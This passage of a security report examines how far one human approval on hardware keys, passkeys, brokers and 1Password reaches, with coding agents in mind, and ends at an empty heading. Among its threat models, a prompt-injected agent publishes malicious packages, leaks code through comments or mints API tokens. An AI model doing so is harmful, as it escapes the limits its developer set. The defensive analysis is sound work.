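Developers can use security keys outside the browser through OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software. Its `ssh-keygen` command creates keys of two types, `ecdsa-sk` and `ed25519-sk`, where "sk" stands for security key. As with any SSH key, the command writes a public key file and a private key file, but the second file does not contain a usable private key. It contains:

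- the public key
- an application name, normally `ssh:`
- a byte of settings, including whether to ask for a touch
- a key handle, which the security key needs in order to find or reconstruct the private key

On many devices, the handle is an encrypted private key that only the same device can decrypt, so a stolen copy, like a stolen TPM key file, is useless on any other device.

According to OpenSSH, the device signs the following data:

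SHA-256(application name) ∥ flags ∥ counter ∥ extensions ∥ SHA-256(message)

OpenSSH has not defined any extensions, so the signed data is again 69 bytes, laid out as in a WebAuthn login. The message takes the place of the client data, and there is no browser to supply an origin. OpenSSH specifies that the finished signature includes the flags and counter in readable form, because the server needs them to reconstruct the signed data.

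Miller (2022) explains in *SSH agent restriction* that the signature in an SSH login covers the login request and the connection's identifier. This identifier differs for each connection, so it serves as a challenge.

Two options control what the person has to do. Each can be set when the developer creates the key and also in the server's file of keys allowed to log in.

| Option | When creating the key | In the server's list of keys |
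|---|---|---|
| **`no-touch-required`** | OpenSSH asks the device to sign without a touch | The server accepts signatures made without a touch |
| **`verify-required`** | The device has to verify the user for each signature, usually with a PIN | The server rejects signatures without the "user verified" flag |

By default, OpenSSH requests a touch and the server requires one, so a developer who creates a key with `no-touch-required` can't log in with it until the server has the matching option. The server's check also limits what malware can do with the key file. A script could change the setting in the file and request a signature from the device without a touch. Some devices would sign, but the "user present" flag would be off and the server would refuse the login.

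The server's list is usually in the user's home directory on that server, so an agent that already has access to the account could add `no-touch-required` to the developer's entry, and the server would not require a touch at the next login. An administrator can prevent this with the `touch-required` setting in the server's main configuration, which overrides the list.

A commit signature from an `-sk` key records whether someone touched the key, but a program that checks only whether the signature is valid will also accept a commit signed without a touch. To require a touch, the repository has to check the touch flag before accepting the commit.

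The developer can also restrict a loaded key to named servers. Since version 8.9, OpenSSH's ssh-agent can enforce this by refusing login requests for any others. This helps when a developer forwards ssh-agent to a remote machine, because an attacker in control of that machine can otherwise request a login to any server and hope the developer touches the security key. Miller describes two limits that matter for coding agents. An attacker on a machine that is allowed to use the key can still request the permitted logins, and a restricted key cannot sign git commits at all. The restriction does less on the developer's own laptop, because malware there can take the key file and contact the security key without going through ssh-agent.

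A website's passkey can't directly replace the SSH key in git, because WebAuthn signs client data in its own format. The website can use a document's hash as the challenge, as Ganesan proposes for permissions that a person grants to an agent. According to self issued (2026), a blog on identity standards, a proposed WebAuthn extension would sign arbitrary data with a separate key linked to the passkey. A service would still need to receive the flags inside the signed data to confirm that someone had touched the device.

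### Synced passkeys

W3C uses the word "passkey" for a FIDO key that works without the user first giving a username. Apple, Google and password managers copy many passkeys between a user's devices, so that someone who loses a phone can still log in. These copied passkeys do not count as non-exportable keys in this report, even though websites use them in the same way as passkeys that stay on one device.

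MDN's *Authenticator data*, a reference page for web developers, describes two more flags that give the service this information. The "backup eligible" flag (value 8) shows whether the authenticator may copy the private key elsewhere. The authenticator sets this flag when it creates the key and cannot change it later. The "backup state" flag (value 16) shows whether a backup currently exists.

| Backup eligible | Backup state | Meaning |
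|---|---|---|
| **Off** | Off | The key belongs to a single device |
| **On** | Off | The key can be backed up, but no backup exists at the moment |
| **On** | On | The key has a backup |
| **Off** | On | Not allowed, so the service must reject the login |

A login with a synced passkey, a touch and a fingerprint has a flags byte of 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29. If the key stays in one device, the byte is 5.

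If passkeys are synced, an attacker who takes over the account that stores them and gets past its recovery checks may be able to load them onto another phone. The attacker can then use their own fingerprint, and the phone will correctly report that it verified its user. The flags show that a person approved the login on an authenticator that had the key, but that authenticator may not be the developer's.

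A registry could accept synced passkeys for reading packages and require a single-device key for publishing. It would need attestation to enforce this reliably, because an authenticator that syncs passkeys can still leave the "backup eligible" flag off. Yubico, which makes YubiKey security keys, describes the flag in its software documentation as a hint and "not a guarantee" without trusted attestation. The stricter rule also means that developers have to register a second security key in case the first one breaks.

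### Cached touches in smart-card mode

A YubiKey can also act as a smart card, and some developers use this mode for SSH through PKCS#11. This mode has its own touch setting, which the developer chooses when creating a key. The options are never, always and cached. With caching, one touch also covers further signatures for 15 seconds.

This approval window is short, but fifteen seconds is long enough for a user to sign a batch of commits and for a waiting script to log in to a server. If malware could get ten signatures a second from the device, one touch would allow about 150 signatures, compared with one under the "always" setting.

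The service can't detect this from the signature, because smart-card signatures don't contain FIDO's flags. Yubico's attestation certificates for smart-card keys can show which touch setting the developer chose, but not whether a new touch came before a particular signature. A developer who wants the service to detect each touch should use an `-sk` key.

### Secrets from a security key

Security keys can also output secrets, through a FIDO extension called hmac-secret. The device keeps a random value *R* for each login key. A program sends an input *x*, and the device returns the keyed hash HMAC(*R*, *x*). Websites get access to this through a WebAuthn extension called PRF, short for pseudo-random function. The browser first hashes the website's input together with a fixed label:

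*x* = SHA-256("WebAuthn PRF" ∥ 0x00 ∥ input)

The label keeps websites from requesting the outputs that other software on the computer uses, for example to unlock an encrypted disk. PRF also requires user verification when it uses hmac-secret, even if the website requested only a touch.

The output is 32 bytes long and is always the same for the same input, so it is suitable as an encryption key. A password manager can use it to encrypt a vault, so someone who steals the vault can't open it without the security key.

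For the vault, however, the touch approves only the release of the 32 bytes. Malware that copies them from the password manager's memory can decrypt a stolen copy of the vault without the security key.

W3C suggests changing the encryption key each time the password manager decrypts the vault. PRF can process two inputs in one request, so the password manager can decrypt the vault with the old output and immediately re-encrypt it with a new one. A stolen output will not open later versions of the vault, though it will still open any old copy the attacker has.

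A website can also leak the output by accident. WebAuthn has a standard function that packages the authenticator's response for sending to the server, and the package includes the PRF output. A site that wants to keep the encryption key on the user's device has to remove the PRF output before sending the package.

Another extension, largeBlob, lets a website store a small amount of data with a login key and read it back after an approved login. If that data is an API token, the approval again releases a reusable secret.

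### EUCLEAK

In September 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, published an attack called EUCLEAK that could copy private keys out of YubiKeys. It exploited a flaw in a cryptographic library from Infineon, which made the chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years despite many security certifications.

Like TPM-FAIL, the attack targeted the secret random number *k* in an ECDSA signature. To compute a signature, the device needs the inverse of *k*, and the time Infineon's library took to calculate it depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during the calculation and used them to work out *k*. Roche then calculated the private key using the same equation as in TPM-FAIL.

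The attacker needed the security key for a few minutes and had to open its case to place a probe next to the chip. The equipment cost about €11,000, and the later calculations took around a day. For some accounts, the attacker also needed the owner's password or PIN. An install script or a hijacked agent could not have carried out the physical steps, so the attack mattered mostly to people a well-equipped thief might target individually.

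The flaw affected YubiKey 5 and Security Key series keys with firmware older than version 5.7, and other products that used Infineon's library. Yubico had replaced the library with its own in version 5.7, released in May 2024. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so anyone with an older key has to replace it or accept the risk.

If a service such as the registry had saved the attestation from each registration, it could also find the accounts that used affected models and ask their owners to register a new key. Some attestation certificates include the firmware version, which would let the service skip owners who already had the corrected firmware.

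## How the service's protocol limits what an approval covers

A chip or security key can require a touch only when a program requests a signature, and a program requests one only when the service's protocol calls for it. Even with excellent hardware, a developer can therefore approve each request to the service only if the service requires a signature on each one. Many services require a signature only at login, and a service that accepts an API token never requires one.

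### What each protocol signs

The table assumes that the key stays in hardware and needs a new touch for every signature, with no approval window.

| Protocol | What the key signs | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| **API key** | Nothing | Every request until the key expires or someone revokes it |
| **SSH login** | The connection's identifier, the username and the login request | One connection and every command sent over it |
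| **Signed commit** | The commit's data | One commit |
| **Passkey login** | The authenticator data and a hash of the client data | One login and everything done in the session that follows |
| **Mutual TLS** | A hash of the connection's opening messages | One connection, every request on it, and often later connections that resume it |
| **AWS Signature Version 4** | The time, method, address, some headers and usually a hash of the body | One request, but only if the hardware computes the whole signature |
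| **DPoP** | The method, address, time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token | One request |
| **Device Bound Session Credentials** | A challenge, an address, the time and the session's identifier | One short-lived cookie and every request made with it |

TLS is the encryption protocol behind https addresses. Normally only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the client also has a certificate and signs a hash of the messages that opened the connection. The client can then send any number of requests without using its private key again. The server can also give the client a ticket, valid for up to seven days in TLS 1.3, for resuming the session later without a new signature. An administrator who wants a touch for every connection therefore has to turn resumption off.

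AWS's "signature" is a keyed hash, computed from a secret access key that Amazon also knows. The customer's tool signs each request with five HMACs in a row:

*k*₁ = HMAC("AWS4" ∥ secret access key, date)

*k*₂ = HMAC(*k*₁, region)

*k*₃ = HMAC(*k*₂, service)

*k*₄ = HMAC(*k*₃, "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(*k*₄, summary of the request)

An AWS request carries a signature computed from the secret access key, not the key itself, and AWS usually rejects the request if it arrives more than five minutes after its stated time. Someone who intercepts one request cannot turn it into a different one. On a developer's laptop, however, Amazon's tools normally read the secret access key from a file or an environment variable. A fingerprint check in front of that key controls only its retrieval, so one approval has the same effect as releasing an API key.

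A chip that can compute HMACs could hold the secret access key instead, but it would have to do all five steps itself. If it did only the first and returned *k*₁, a program could use that value to sign any request dated that day, in any region and for any service the key can reach.

### One touch opens an SSH connection

Suppose the agent in the release example also has to restart a web server after the upload, and the developer logs in to that server with an OpenSSH key that needs a touch:

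1. The agent runs `ssh`, which connects to the server. The two sides agree on encryption keys for this connection and on an identifier for it.
2. `ssh` asks the security key to sign a login request that includes the identifier and the username.
3. The developer touches the security key, and `ssh` sends the signature to the server.
4. The server checks the signature and accepts the login.
5. The agent sends the restart command, encrypted with the connection's keys.
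6. The agent sends as many further commands as it likes in the same way.

Steps 5 and 6 do not use the security key. The SSH standard recommends agreeing on new encryption keys after each gigabyte of data or each hour, but this does not require the user to log in again, so a connection that stays open all day needs only one touch.

Other programs may be able to use the connection too. With OpenSSH's multiplexing feature, one `ssh` process keeps a connection open and other `ssh` commands reuse it through a local socket. Developers turn it on to avoid repeated logins. While the connection is open, a malicious install script under the same account can use the socket to run commands on the server without a prompt appearing.

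In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) used multiplexing when they measured the delay their credential broker added to SSH commands. In each of ten rounds, they opened one connection and timed 50 commands over it. If their key had needed a touch, ten touches would have covered all 500 commands. Without the broker, the median command took 7.47 milliseconds on a local test server. At that speed, a script could run about 40,000 commands in the five minutes after one touch, although a distant server would respond more slowly.

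The server's administrator can limit a login to a single command by naming that command in the key's entry in the server's list of keys. The server then runs that command no matter what the client requests. A key restricted to a restart script can only restart the server, though a client can still do that repeatedly over one connection.

Git normally opens a new SSH connection for each push or fetch, so each push or fetch needs a touch. But the signature covers only the login, so one touch can allow a push containing any number of commits and branches.

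### One passkey login returns a cookie

The developer's passkey login at registry.example ends in much the same way:

1. Once the registry has checked the security key's signature, it creates a session and sends the browser a cookie containing a long random value.
2. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request.
3. The registry finds the session that matches the cookie and treats the request as the developer's.

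The cookie is therefore a bearer secret, which a thief can use from another computer unless the registry checks something else as well.

*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how malware steals cookies by copying those already in the browser, or by waiting for the user to log in to more accounts and then taking the new ones. The paper concludes that no operating system can reliably prevent this with software alone, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep their cookies.

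Command-line tools have the same weakness. A developer can log in to GitHub's tool with a passkey in a browser, but the tool then receives an access token that it may store in a readable file.

The service decides how long one login lasts. According to *OAuth Improvements*, the social network Bluesky allows sessions of up to two weeks for apps that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as those that run entirely in a browser. Apps that can authenticate themselves get up to two years. Each access token lasts 15 minutes in Bluesky's own implementation, but the app can keep getting new ones without involving the user. If it replaced the token every 15 minutes, one approval would lead to 1,344 tokens in two weeks or about 70,000 in two years.

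A registry could instead require another passkey signature before each upload. The developer would then approve every publication separately, even with the session already open, but only because the registry had added that check to its protocol.

### DPoP

DPoP, the standard for tying access tokens to a private key, extends OAuth, which many services use to give programs limited access to an account. The exchange has four steps:

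1. The program creates a key pair and requests a token from the service's authorization server. It attaches a proof, which is a short message signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server issues an access token tied to the public key.
3. For each request to the service, the program sends the token together with a new proof.
4. The service checks that the proof's signature is valid, that its public key is the one tied to the token, and that the proof matches the request.

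A proof contains the request's method (such as GET or POST), its address without the query part and a hash of the access token, along with the identifier, creation time and optional nonce that protect against replay. It does not cover the request's body or most of its headers. Fett and colleagues left these out because programs can write the same HTTP message in slightly different ways, which makes it hard to sign reliably.

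In the release example, a DPoP proof for the upload would cover the address the package is sent to, but not the package itself. TLS should stop anyone on the network from swapping the package on its way to the registry, but malware inside the upload program could still swap it before the program encrypts the request.

Including a hash of the access token in each proof limits the attack in which malware prepares proofs with future dates. A proof made for one access token does not work with the next, so a month's worth of proofs becomes useless when a 15-minute token expires. Malware could also take a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, and prepare proofs for that. It still could not use the new access tokens, because a proof prepared in advance cannot include the hash of a token that does not exist yet.

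DPoP does not require a person to approve anything after the login. A DPoP proof has no field that records a touch, and the standard lets the program choose its own key. A developer could make a person approve each use by keeping the key in the Secure Enclave and requiring a fingerprint for every signature, but the service couldn't tell that a fingerprint was required. An agent that made 200 requests would then bring up 200 prompts, so most programs have good reason to use a key that signs without prompting.

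Malicious code inside the program can keep creating proofs, and Fett and colleagues point out that the attacker can use them from the victim's device or another one. In a browser, the code may also be able to start a second login in the background, without any action from the user, and tie the resulting tokens to the attacker's own key. Those tokens keep working on the attacker's device after the victim goes offline.

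Bluesky requires DPoP for every app that uses its OAuth login. The identity company Okta announced support for it in *A leap forward in token security* (2023). According to WorkOS, which sells login software, FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts DPoP as one of two methods. WorkOS also says the Model Context Protocol recommends tokens tied to a key for clients such as AI agents. A particular API may not check proofs even if the identity provider supports DPoP, so a developer still has to look at each service.

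Auth0's *Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP)* names AI agents as a use for the standard, because an outside API can verify that a request comes from the agent and not an unauthorised third party. This helps against someone who steals the agent's token but not against prompt injection, since a hijacked agent still signs its requests with the right key.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) protect browser cookies in a similar way, but the browser signs far less often. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), still a working draft, describes the following process:

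1. After a login, the website sends the browser a challenge and asks it to set up a protected session.
2. The browser creates a key pair, preferably in a TPM or similar hardware, and returns the public key with a signed proof.
3. The website stores the public key and sets a cookie that soon expires.
4. The browser uses the cookie for ordinary requests, without signing them.
5. When a request needs the cookie and it has expired, the browser holds the request back and contacts a refresh address on the website.
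6. The browser signs the website's latest challenge, receives a new cookie and sends the waiting request.

The two kinds of proof contain similar fields:

| | DPoP proof | DBSC proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Unique value** | An identifier chosen by the program (`jti`) | The website's challenge (`jti`) |
| **Address** | The request's address (`htu`) | The address that receives the proof (`aud`) |
| **Method** | The request's method (`htm`) | None |
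| **Time** | Creation time (`iat`) | Creation time (`iat`) |
| **Token or session** | A hash of the access token (`ath`) | The session's identifier, when refreshing (`sub`) |
| **Public key** | In the header (`jwk`) | In the body (`key`) |

A DBSC proof shows only that the browser still has the key, not what the user wants to do on the website. The cookie then authenticates the user's requests.

A thief who copies a ten-minute cookie to another computer has at most ten minutes to use it. At one request a second, that allows 600 requests, compared with 28,800 for a token that works from 09:00 until 17:00. Malware that stays on the laptop could have the session refreshed all day, and the attacker would keep access until some minutes after the developer removed the malware. W3C lists temporary access by such malware among the problems DBSC is not meant to solve, because any program running as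 the user can probably get signatures from the key.

W3C considered building DBSC on WebAuthn but decided against it because WebAuthn keys are for logins that a user deliberately approves, while DBSC needs a key that works without asking the user. Someone who worked for eight hours on a site with ten-minute cookies would otherwise have to touch the sensor up to 48 times to stay logged in. Each touch would also be weak evidence of what the user meant to approve, since it would cover whatever the browser did in the following ten minutes.

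DBSC also depends on the laptop being free of malware when the session begins. Malware that interferes then can register its own key. The website cannot detect this, because Chrome sends only the public key and no attestation of the hardware that holds it.

Chrome brought DBSC to Windows first. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, says it began in version 145, while Ackerman and colleagues say version 146. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for Workspace customers, who cannot turn it off, and available for personal Google accounts. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but publish no figures.

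Chrome's support for DBSC on macOS began to roll out with version 147. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that his Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off the component that creates the keys. At that point, Report URI, a service that Helme works on, had offered DBSC to 10% of its users. If a browser doesn't support DBSC, the website keeps using an ordinary cookie, so a developer cannot assume that a session is protected just because the website offers DBSC.

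DBSC works only in the browser. It would not protect the API token that the agent's upload program uses.

### Approval scope in 1Password's SSH agent

Even when a protocol requires a signature for each action, software between the program and the key can control how often a person must approve. 1Password has an SSH agent, separate from its tool for releasing secrets, that signs for other programs using private keys stored in 1Password. The company says the keys never leave 1Password. The first time a program requests a key, the developer approves with Touch ID, Windows Hello or the account password.

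By default, that approval covers the whole application, including every program it starts, until 1Password locks or quits. 1Password gives the example of a developer who approves a `git pull`, which only fetches other people's changes, and then sees no prompt for a `git push`, which can publish the developer's own.

1Password lets the user change this:

| Setting | What one approval covers |
|---|---|
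| **Each new application (default)** | One key, for the application and everything it starts |
| **Each new application and terminal session** | One key, for one terminal tab and everything it starts |
| **Each new request** | One signature |
| **Approve for all applications** | One key, for every program under the user's account |

All of these except the third create an approval window. By default, it lasts until 1Password locks, but the developer can extend it until 1Password quits or choose 4, 12 or 24 hours. With an hourly limit, the approval remains valid after 1Password locks, and the developer only has to unlock the app again before the next signature.

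Suppose the developer runs a coding agent in one terminal tab and installs a package with a malicious install script in another. Under the default setting, approving the agent's first push also lets the script use the same key. With separate approval for each terminal session, the script would trigger a new prompt. But if the agent installed the package itself, the script would run in the agent's session, and the existing approval would cover it.

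Only the setting that asks for approval of each new request requires approval for each use of the key. Even then, one approval can cover any number of commands, because the approved request can be an SSH login, which opens a connection for them.

1Password holds back a prompt if the application that caused it is not in the foreground, and shows a dot on its own icon instead. This spares users from prompts caused by editors that run `git fetch` in the background, but an agent working in a hidden window may have to wait until the developer notices the dot.

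Unlike the touch requirement on a hardware key, these rules exist only in 1Password's software. That software holds the private key and could sign with it any number of times, so the developer has to trust 1Password to apply the rules.

### A broker for services that accept only a secret

Many services accept nothing except an API key, and a developer can't change that. The developer can still keep the key away from the agent by having a broker send the requests. Jin and colleagues built such a broker, CapSeal, which handles a web request as follows:

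1. The agent connects to CapSeal through a local socket, and CapSeal asks the operating system which process is calling.
2. The agent requests permission for one kind of action, such as sending POST requests to one path on api.example.com. It refers to the API key by name.
3. CapSeal checks this against its policy. It can agree, refuse or require further approval. If it agrees, it gives the agent a handle that works only in this session, for a limited time and number of calls.
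4. The agent sends the handle with the body of its request. It includes a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that nobody can replay the message.
5. CapSeal checks the handle, the method, the host, the path and the size and structure of the body. It rejects any login header that the agent has supplied.
6. CapSeal adds the API key, sends the request, removes credentials from the response and passes the rest to the agent.

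A stolen handle is of little use because CapSeal accepts it only from the session that requested it. The service still receives an ordinary API key and needs no changes.

For SSH, CapSeal runs the remote command itself. Jin and colleagues decided against giving the agent a socket that signs logins, because the agent's use of the resulting access would be hard to limit. Since CapSeal holds the connection, it can check each command against an approved pattern, which neither the security key nor 1Password's SSH agent can do. It also checks that the server has the expected host key and limits the length of the output.

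Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent direct access to the secret. Prompts asking for an API key exposed it every time in those two setups and never with CapSeal. CapSeal's result is close to what its design guarantees, since the agent does not have the key. None of the three setups leaked an SSH key.

A second test used scripted prompts to try using credentials on the wrong host or path, or running forbidden SSH commands. No attempt succeeded on any of the three systems, including the two without CapSeal's controls, so the result doesn't show that CapSeal prevents misuse. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials without a success.

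In tests against local servers, CapSeal added only 0.149 milliseconds to the median web request and 0.208 milliseconds to the median SSH command. Jin and colleagues only propose running the broker in protected hardware or storing its secrets there.

CapSeal could also ask a person to approve each request. Its permission requests have a field for extra approval, but the SSH example from the paper's test run sets it to "None", and the tests did not measure approval by people. If a broker did require a fingerprint for every request, an API key would have something like per-use approval. The check would depend on the broker's software, and anyone who got the key another way could avoid it.

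The broker also has to be isolated from the agent. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system provides this isolation and that the attacker doesn't have administrator access. If the broker ran under the developer's own account on a laptop and kept its keys in a file there, an install script could probably read that file. A separate account, container or machine would be safer.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker of this kind, designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The broker runs as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's. To call Anthropic's model, the agent sends a request without a key to the sidecar at a local address. The sidecar checks the request's destination and size, and how often the agent is making requests. It then adds the API key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the answer.

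The paper's summary presents the sidecars as part of a deployed system, but its later sections describe them as the target of a migration, with the company's machines still keeping credentials in files that only one account can read. Maiti reports no measurements of the sidecar.

Maiti measured the problem that the sidecar is meant to solve. A security check of the nine machines in March 2026 found 12 credentials, including a GitHub token, in the shell configuration of one machine. On two machines, every account could read the file that held the agent's credentials. The company fixed the four most serious problems the same day, but it had not yet resolved the tokens in workspace files on two machines when Maiti wrote the paper.

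### 1Password for Claude

1Password's integration with Claude supplies the secret at login and plays no part after that. Claude asks to sign in to a website, the developer chooses an item in 1Password's own prompt, and 1Password's browser extension fills in the password and submits the form. According to 1Password, Claude stops reading the page while this happens. If the login fails, the extension clears the password from the page before Claude resumes reading it.

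According to 1Password's documentation, Claude receives the approved items' titles, usernames or email addresses, and saved websites, along with messages reporting success or failure. It does not receive passwords. The extension fills a password only on a website that matches the item, so a fake login page on another domain should get nothing. These are the vendor's descriptions of its design, not test results.

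One approval covers one agent session, and each new session needs a new approval prompt. The extension keeps the selected items encrypted in memory until Claude finishes, the browser closes or nine hours have passed.

After the login, Claude controls a browser that is signed in to the website as the developer. CapSeal would check each request at this stage, but 1Password leaves Claude's behaviour on the website to Anthropic's safeguards. If the site lets a logged-in user create an API token, Claude might be able to create one and read it from the page, in which case keeping the password secret would have done little to limit what Claude could do.

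### What a broker still permits

A broker cannot distinguish a useful request from a harmful one if its policy allows both. Suppose the developer puts the registry token in a broker and allows only uploads of one library. A hijacked agent could no longer send the token to an attacker or publish other packages. It could still publish a malicious version of that library, and the registry would accept it because the broker adds the real token.

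Limits on quantity reduce the damage from some attacks. If TanStack's releases had gone through a broker that allowed two uploads a day, the attacker could have published two malicious versions that day instead of 84. The broker would have to be the only way to get permission to publish.

The policy also has to cover the service's responses. If it lets the agent call an endpoint that creates tokens, the response will contain a new bearer token, and a filter that removes only the stored key would pass that token to the agent.

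An agent can also get around a broker through the data it sends out. An agent allowed to post comments on GitHub can copy private source code into a public comment without learning the GitHub token. To prevent this, the broker would have to restrict which repositories the agent can post to, or someone would have to read each comment before the broker sends it.

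## Whether the person knows what is being signed

A person could stop a harmful request by reading it before approving it, but TPMs and most security keys have no screen. The device usually doesn't receive the request either. A program on the computer hashes the commit or login request and sends the device only the hash, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256. Nobody can work out the request from the hash, so adding a screen would not be enough.

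OpenSSH also sends a security key the application name, but this is normally `ssh:` for every server and every commit. A touch therefore shows that someone was at the device when it signed, but not that they meant to approve that particular request or knew what it was.

### A prompt at the expected moment

Suppose the developer in the release example types `git push` and waits for the security key to blink. Just before the push reaches the key, a malicious install script sends the key a request to sign a login to the company's production server. The key blinks, the developer touches it, and the script is logged in. The key then blinks again for the push. This second blink is the only clue to the attack, but the developer assumes that the first touch did not register and touches the key again.

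OpenSSH's developers have described this weakness in their own software. A user can set ssh-agent to show a confirmation window before each use of a key, but Miller says that people seldom do this and that the window is "somewhat easy to phish" if an attacker knows when the user is likely to connect. The window cannot show which server the login is for or which machines forwarded the request. Miller thinks a touch on a FIDO key gives a little more protection, but an attacker can exploit it in the same way.

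OpenSSH's destination restrictions are a partial answer. They work like this:

1. The developer loads a key into ssh-agent with a list of the servers it may log in to, and optionally the usernames. OpenSSH looks up each server's host key, the public key that identifies the server.
2. When `ssh` connects to a server, it gives ssh-agent the connection's identifier, the server's host key and a signature from the server that links the two. The agent checks this signature.
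3. `ssh` then sends the login request for signing. ssh-agent receives the whole request, not a hash, and reads the connection's identifier and the username from it.
4. ssh-agent signs only if the server and username are on the developer's list.

If the developer had restricted the key to GitHub, ssh-agent would have refused the script's login to the production server, whether or not the developer was paying attention, and the security key's light would not have blinked. To get around this restriction, the script would have had to bypass ssh-agent and contact the security key directly.

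The restriction is less reliable when several machines forward a request, because an attacker who controls one of them can make the route look longer than it is. The attacker can't fake the final destination, because the signature on a forwarded login also covers that server's host key. A commit has no destination to compare with the list of allowed destinations, so a restricted key cannot sign one.

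### The Bybit theft

Hardware with a screen can also fail to protect people who don't check what it shows. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by getting its staff to approve the wrong transaction on their hardware devices. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the loss included 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

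Bybit kept the ether in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract carried out a transaction only if at least three authorised people had signed it. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with Ledger devices, which keep a private key in hardware and have their own screens.

The attackers first broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company behind the website. Investigators quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025) found that someone had replaced one of the website's JavaScript files with a malicious version on 19 February at 15:29 UTC. It took effect at Bybit's next transaction, almost 47 hours later. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the security company Sygnia found the altered code on every computer Bybit had used to start and sign the transaction.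 At that stage Sygnia had found no break-in to Bybit's own systems. The code ran only for Bybit's contract and one other address, so other customers noticed nothing.

Rivas and colleagues worked out from the code what happened when a Bybit employee signed:

1. The employee opened what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets.
2. The code saved a copy of the transaction, then replaced its recipient, its data and its type of operation.
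3. The employee's hardware device received the altered transaction, and the employee approved it.
4. The code put the original details back beside the new signature. The next signer would therefore again see the expected transfer on the website.
5. Once there were enough signatures, the attackers sent the altered transaction to the blockchain themselves.

The replacement transaction made Bybit's contract use its own permissions to run code from the attackers' contract, an operation called a delegatecall. The function it ran was named "transfer", but it moved no money. It replaced the stored address of the program that Bybit's contract runs with the address of the attackers' program. The attackers then used that program to empty the contract.

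| | What the signers saw or approved |
|---|---|
| **On the website** | Probably the transfer they expected |
| **On the hardware device** | Probably the altered transaction, as technical fields or only a hash |
| **What they signed** | Permission to replace the contract's program |

Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the first two rows because they did not have the signers' screens. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* likewise describes a website showing a legitimate transaction with the intended destination. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, says that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, admitted that he had not fully verified the transaction on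 his Ledger.

Requiring several signers should protect against one person's mistake, but all of them relied on the same website, so one altered file deceived them all. The cryptography worked as designed, and the attackers got no more signatures than people had approved, but they needed signatures on only one transaction.

The attackers who stole from the exchange Binance in October 2026 may also have done so without stealing its private keys. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites Binance's preliminary estimate of $6.3 billion in losses and its statement that it had found no evidence of leaked keys. The investigation was not finished. An earlier update suggested that the attackers got in through a laptop and an internal service, so software may have requested the signatures without anyone approving them.

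### What a readable display would change

EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for readable signing requests, divides a message into named fields. Some hardware wallets can show these fields on their own screens. This helps even if an attacker controls the laptop, because the wallet displays the data it is about to sign.

At Bybit, such a display would have shown an operation type of 1 instead of the usual 0, an unfamiliar address, and a long string of hexadecimal digits. A careful signer could have stopped the theft by asking about any of these, but Rivas and colleagues explain why the warning signs would have been easy to miss. The harmful part was in the long string, and EIP-712 does not decode an instruction placed inside another instruction. Bybit's signers had also approved a genuine transaction with operation type 1 on 14 January, to move a different token.

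A wallet that decoded the string might not have helped much either. The attackers had copied the name and format of an ordinary token transfer, so a simple decoder could have shown the request as a transfer of zero tokens. To give a useful warning, the wallet would have needed to detect that the code at that address was not a token, or that a delegatecall could replace the contract's program.

Experienced users have trouble with these requests too. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, three quarters of whom had used cryptocurrency wallets for over a year. Most said they checked the amount (78%) and the recipient (71%), but they found function names hard to understand. In a second study, 30 people said which simulated requests they would sign. They accepted a request from a suspicious contract 43% of the time, the same rate as for an ordinary spending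 request, and 40% would have signed a phishing request.

Qin and Duan then built a prototype that explains requests in plain language and points out risks. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately and with less mental effort than those with an ordinary wallet screen. This is good evidence that clearer wording helps, but the test did not cover an attacker who has taken over the software that writes the explanation, as the attackers at Bybit had done with the website.

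European payment rules require more than a clear display. Under dynamic linking, the code that approves a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Syed and colleagues propose something similar for cryptocurrency exchanges. The customer's confirmed instructions would go directly to independent checkers, which would decode the exact bytes awaiting signature and compare them with the instructions. The signer would compute its own hash from those bytes instead of accepting one from the exchange's servers. In a test with synthetic requests, a small model of the checks rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 good ones, but it did not authenticate customers or read real transactions.

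An exchange can also make transactions easier to understand by limiting what its contract can do. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed a contract that could only make transfers, with no delegatecall. With such a contract, the signers could still have approved a transfer to a thief, but the device could have shown the recipient and amount in readable form.

A commit is harder to display than a payment because no short summary covers what it does. A prompt listing the repository and the changed files would help a developer notice a commit to the wrong project, but would not show that one altered line in a build script steals passwords. The developer has to review the change itself, and then needs some assurance that the signed commit contains the same files.

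### Agents that can ask a hardware key to sign

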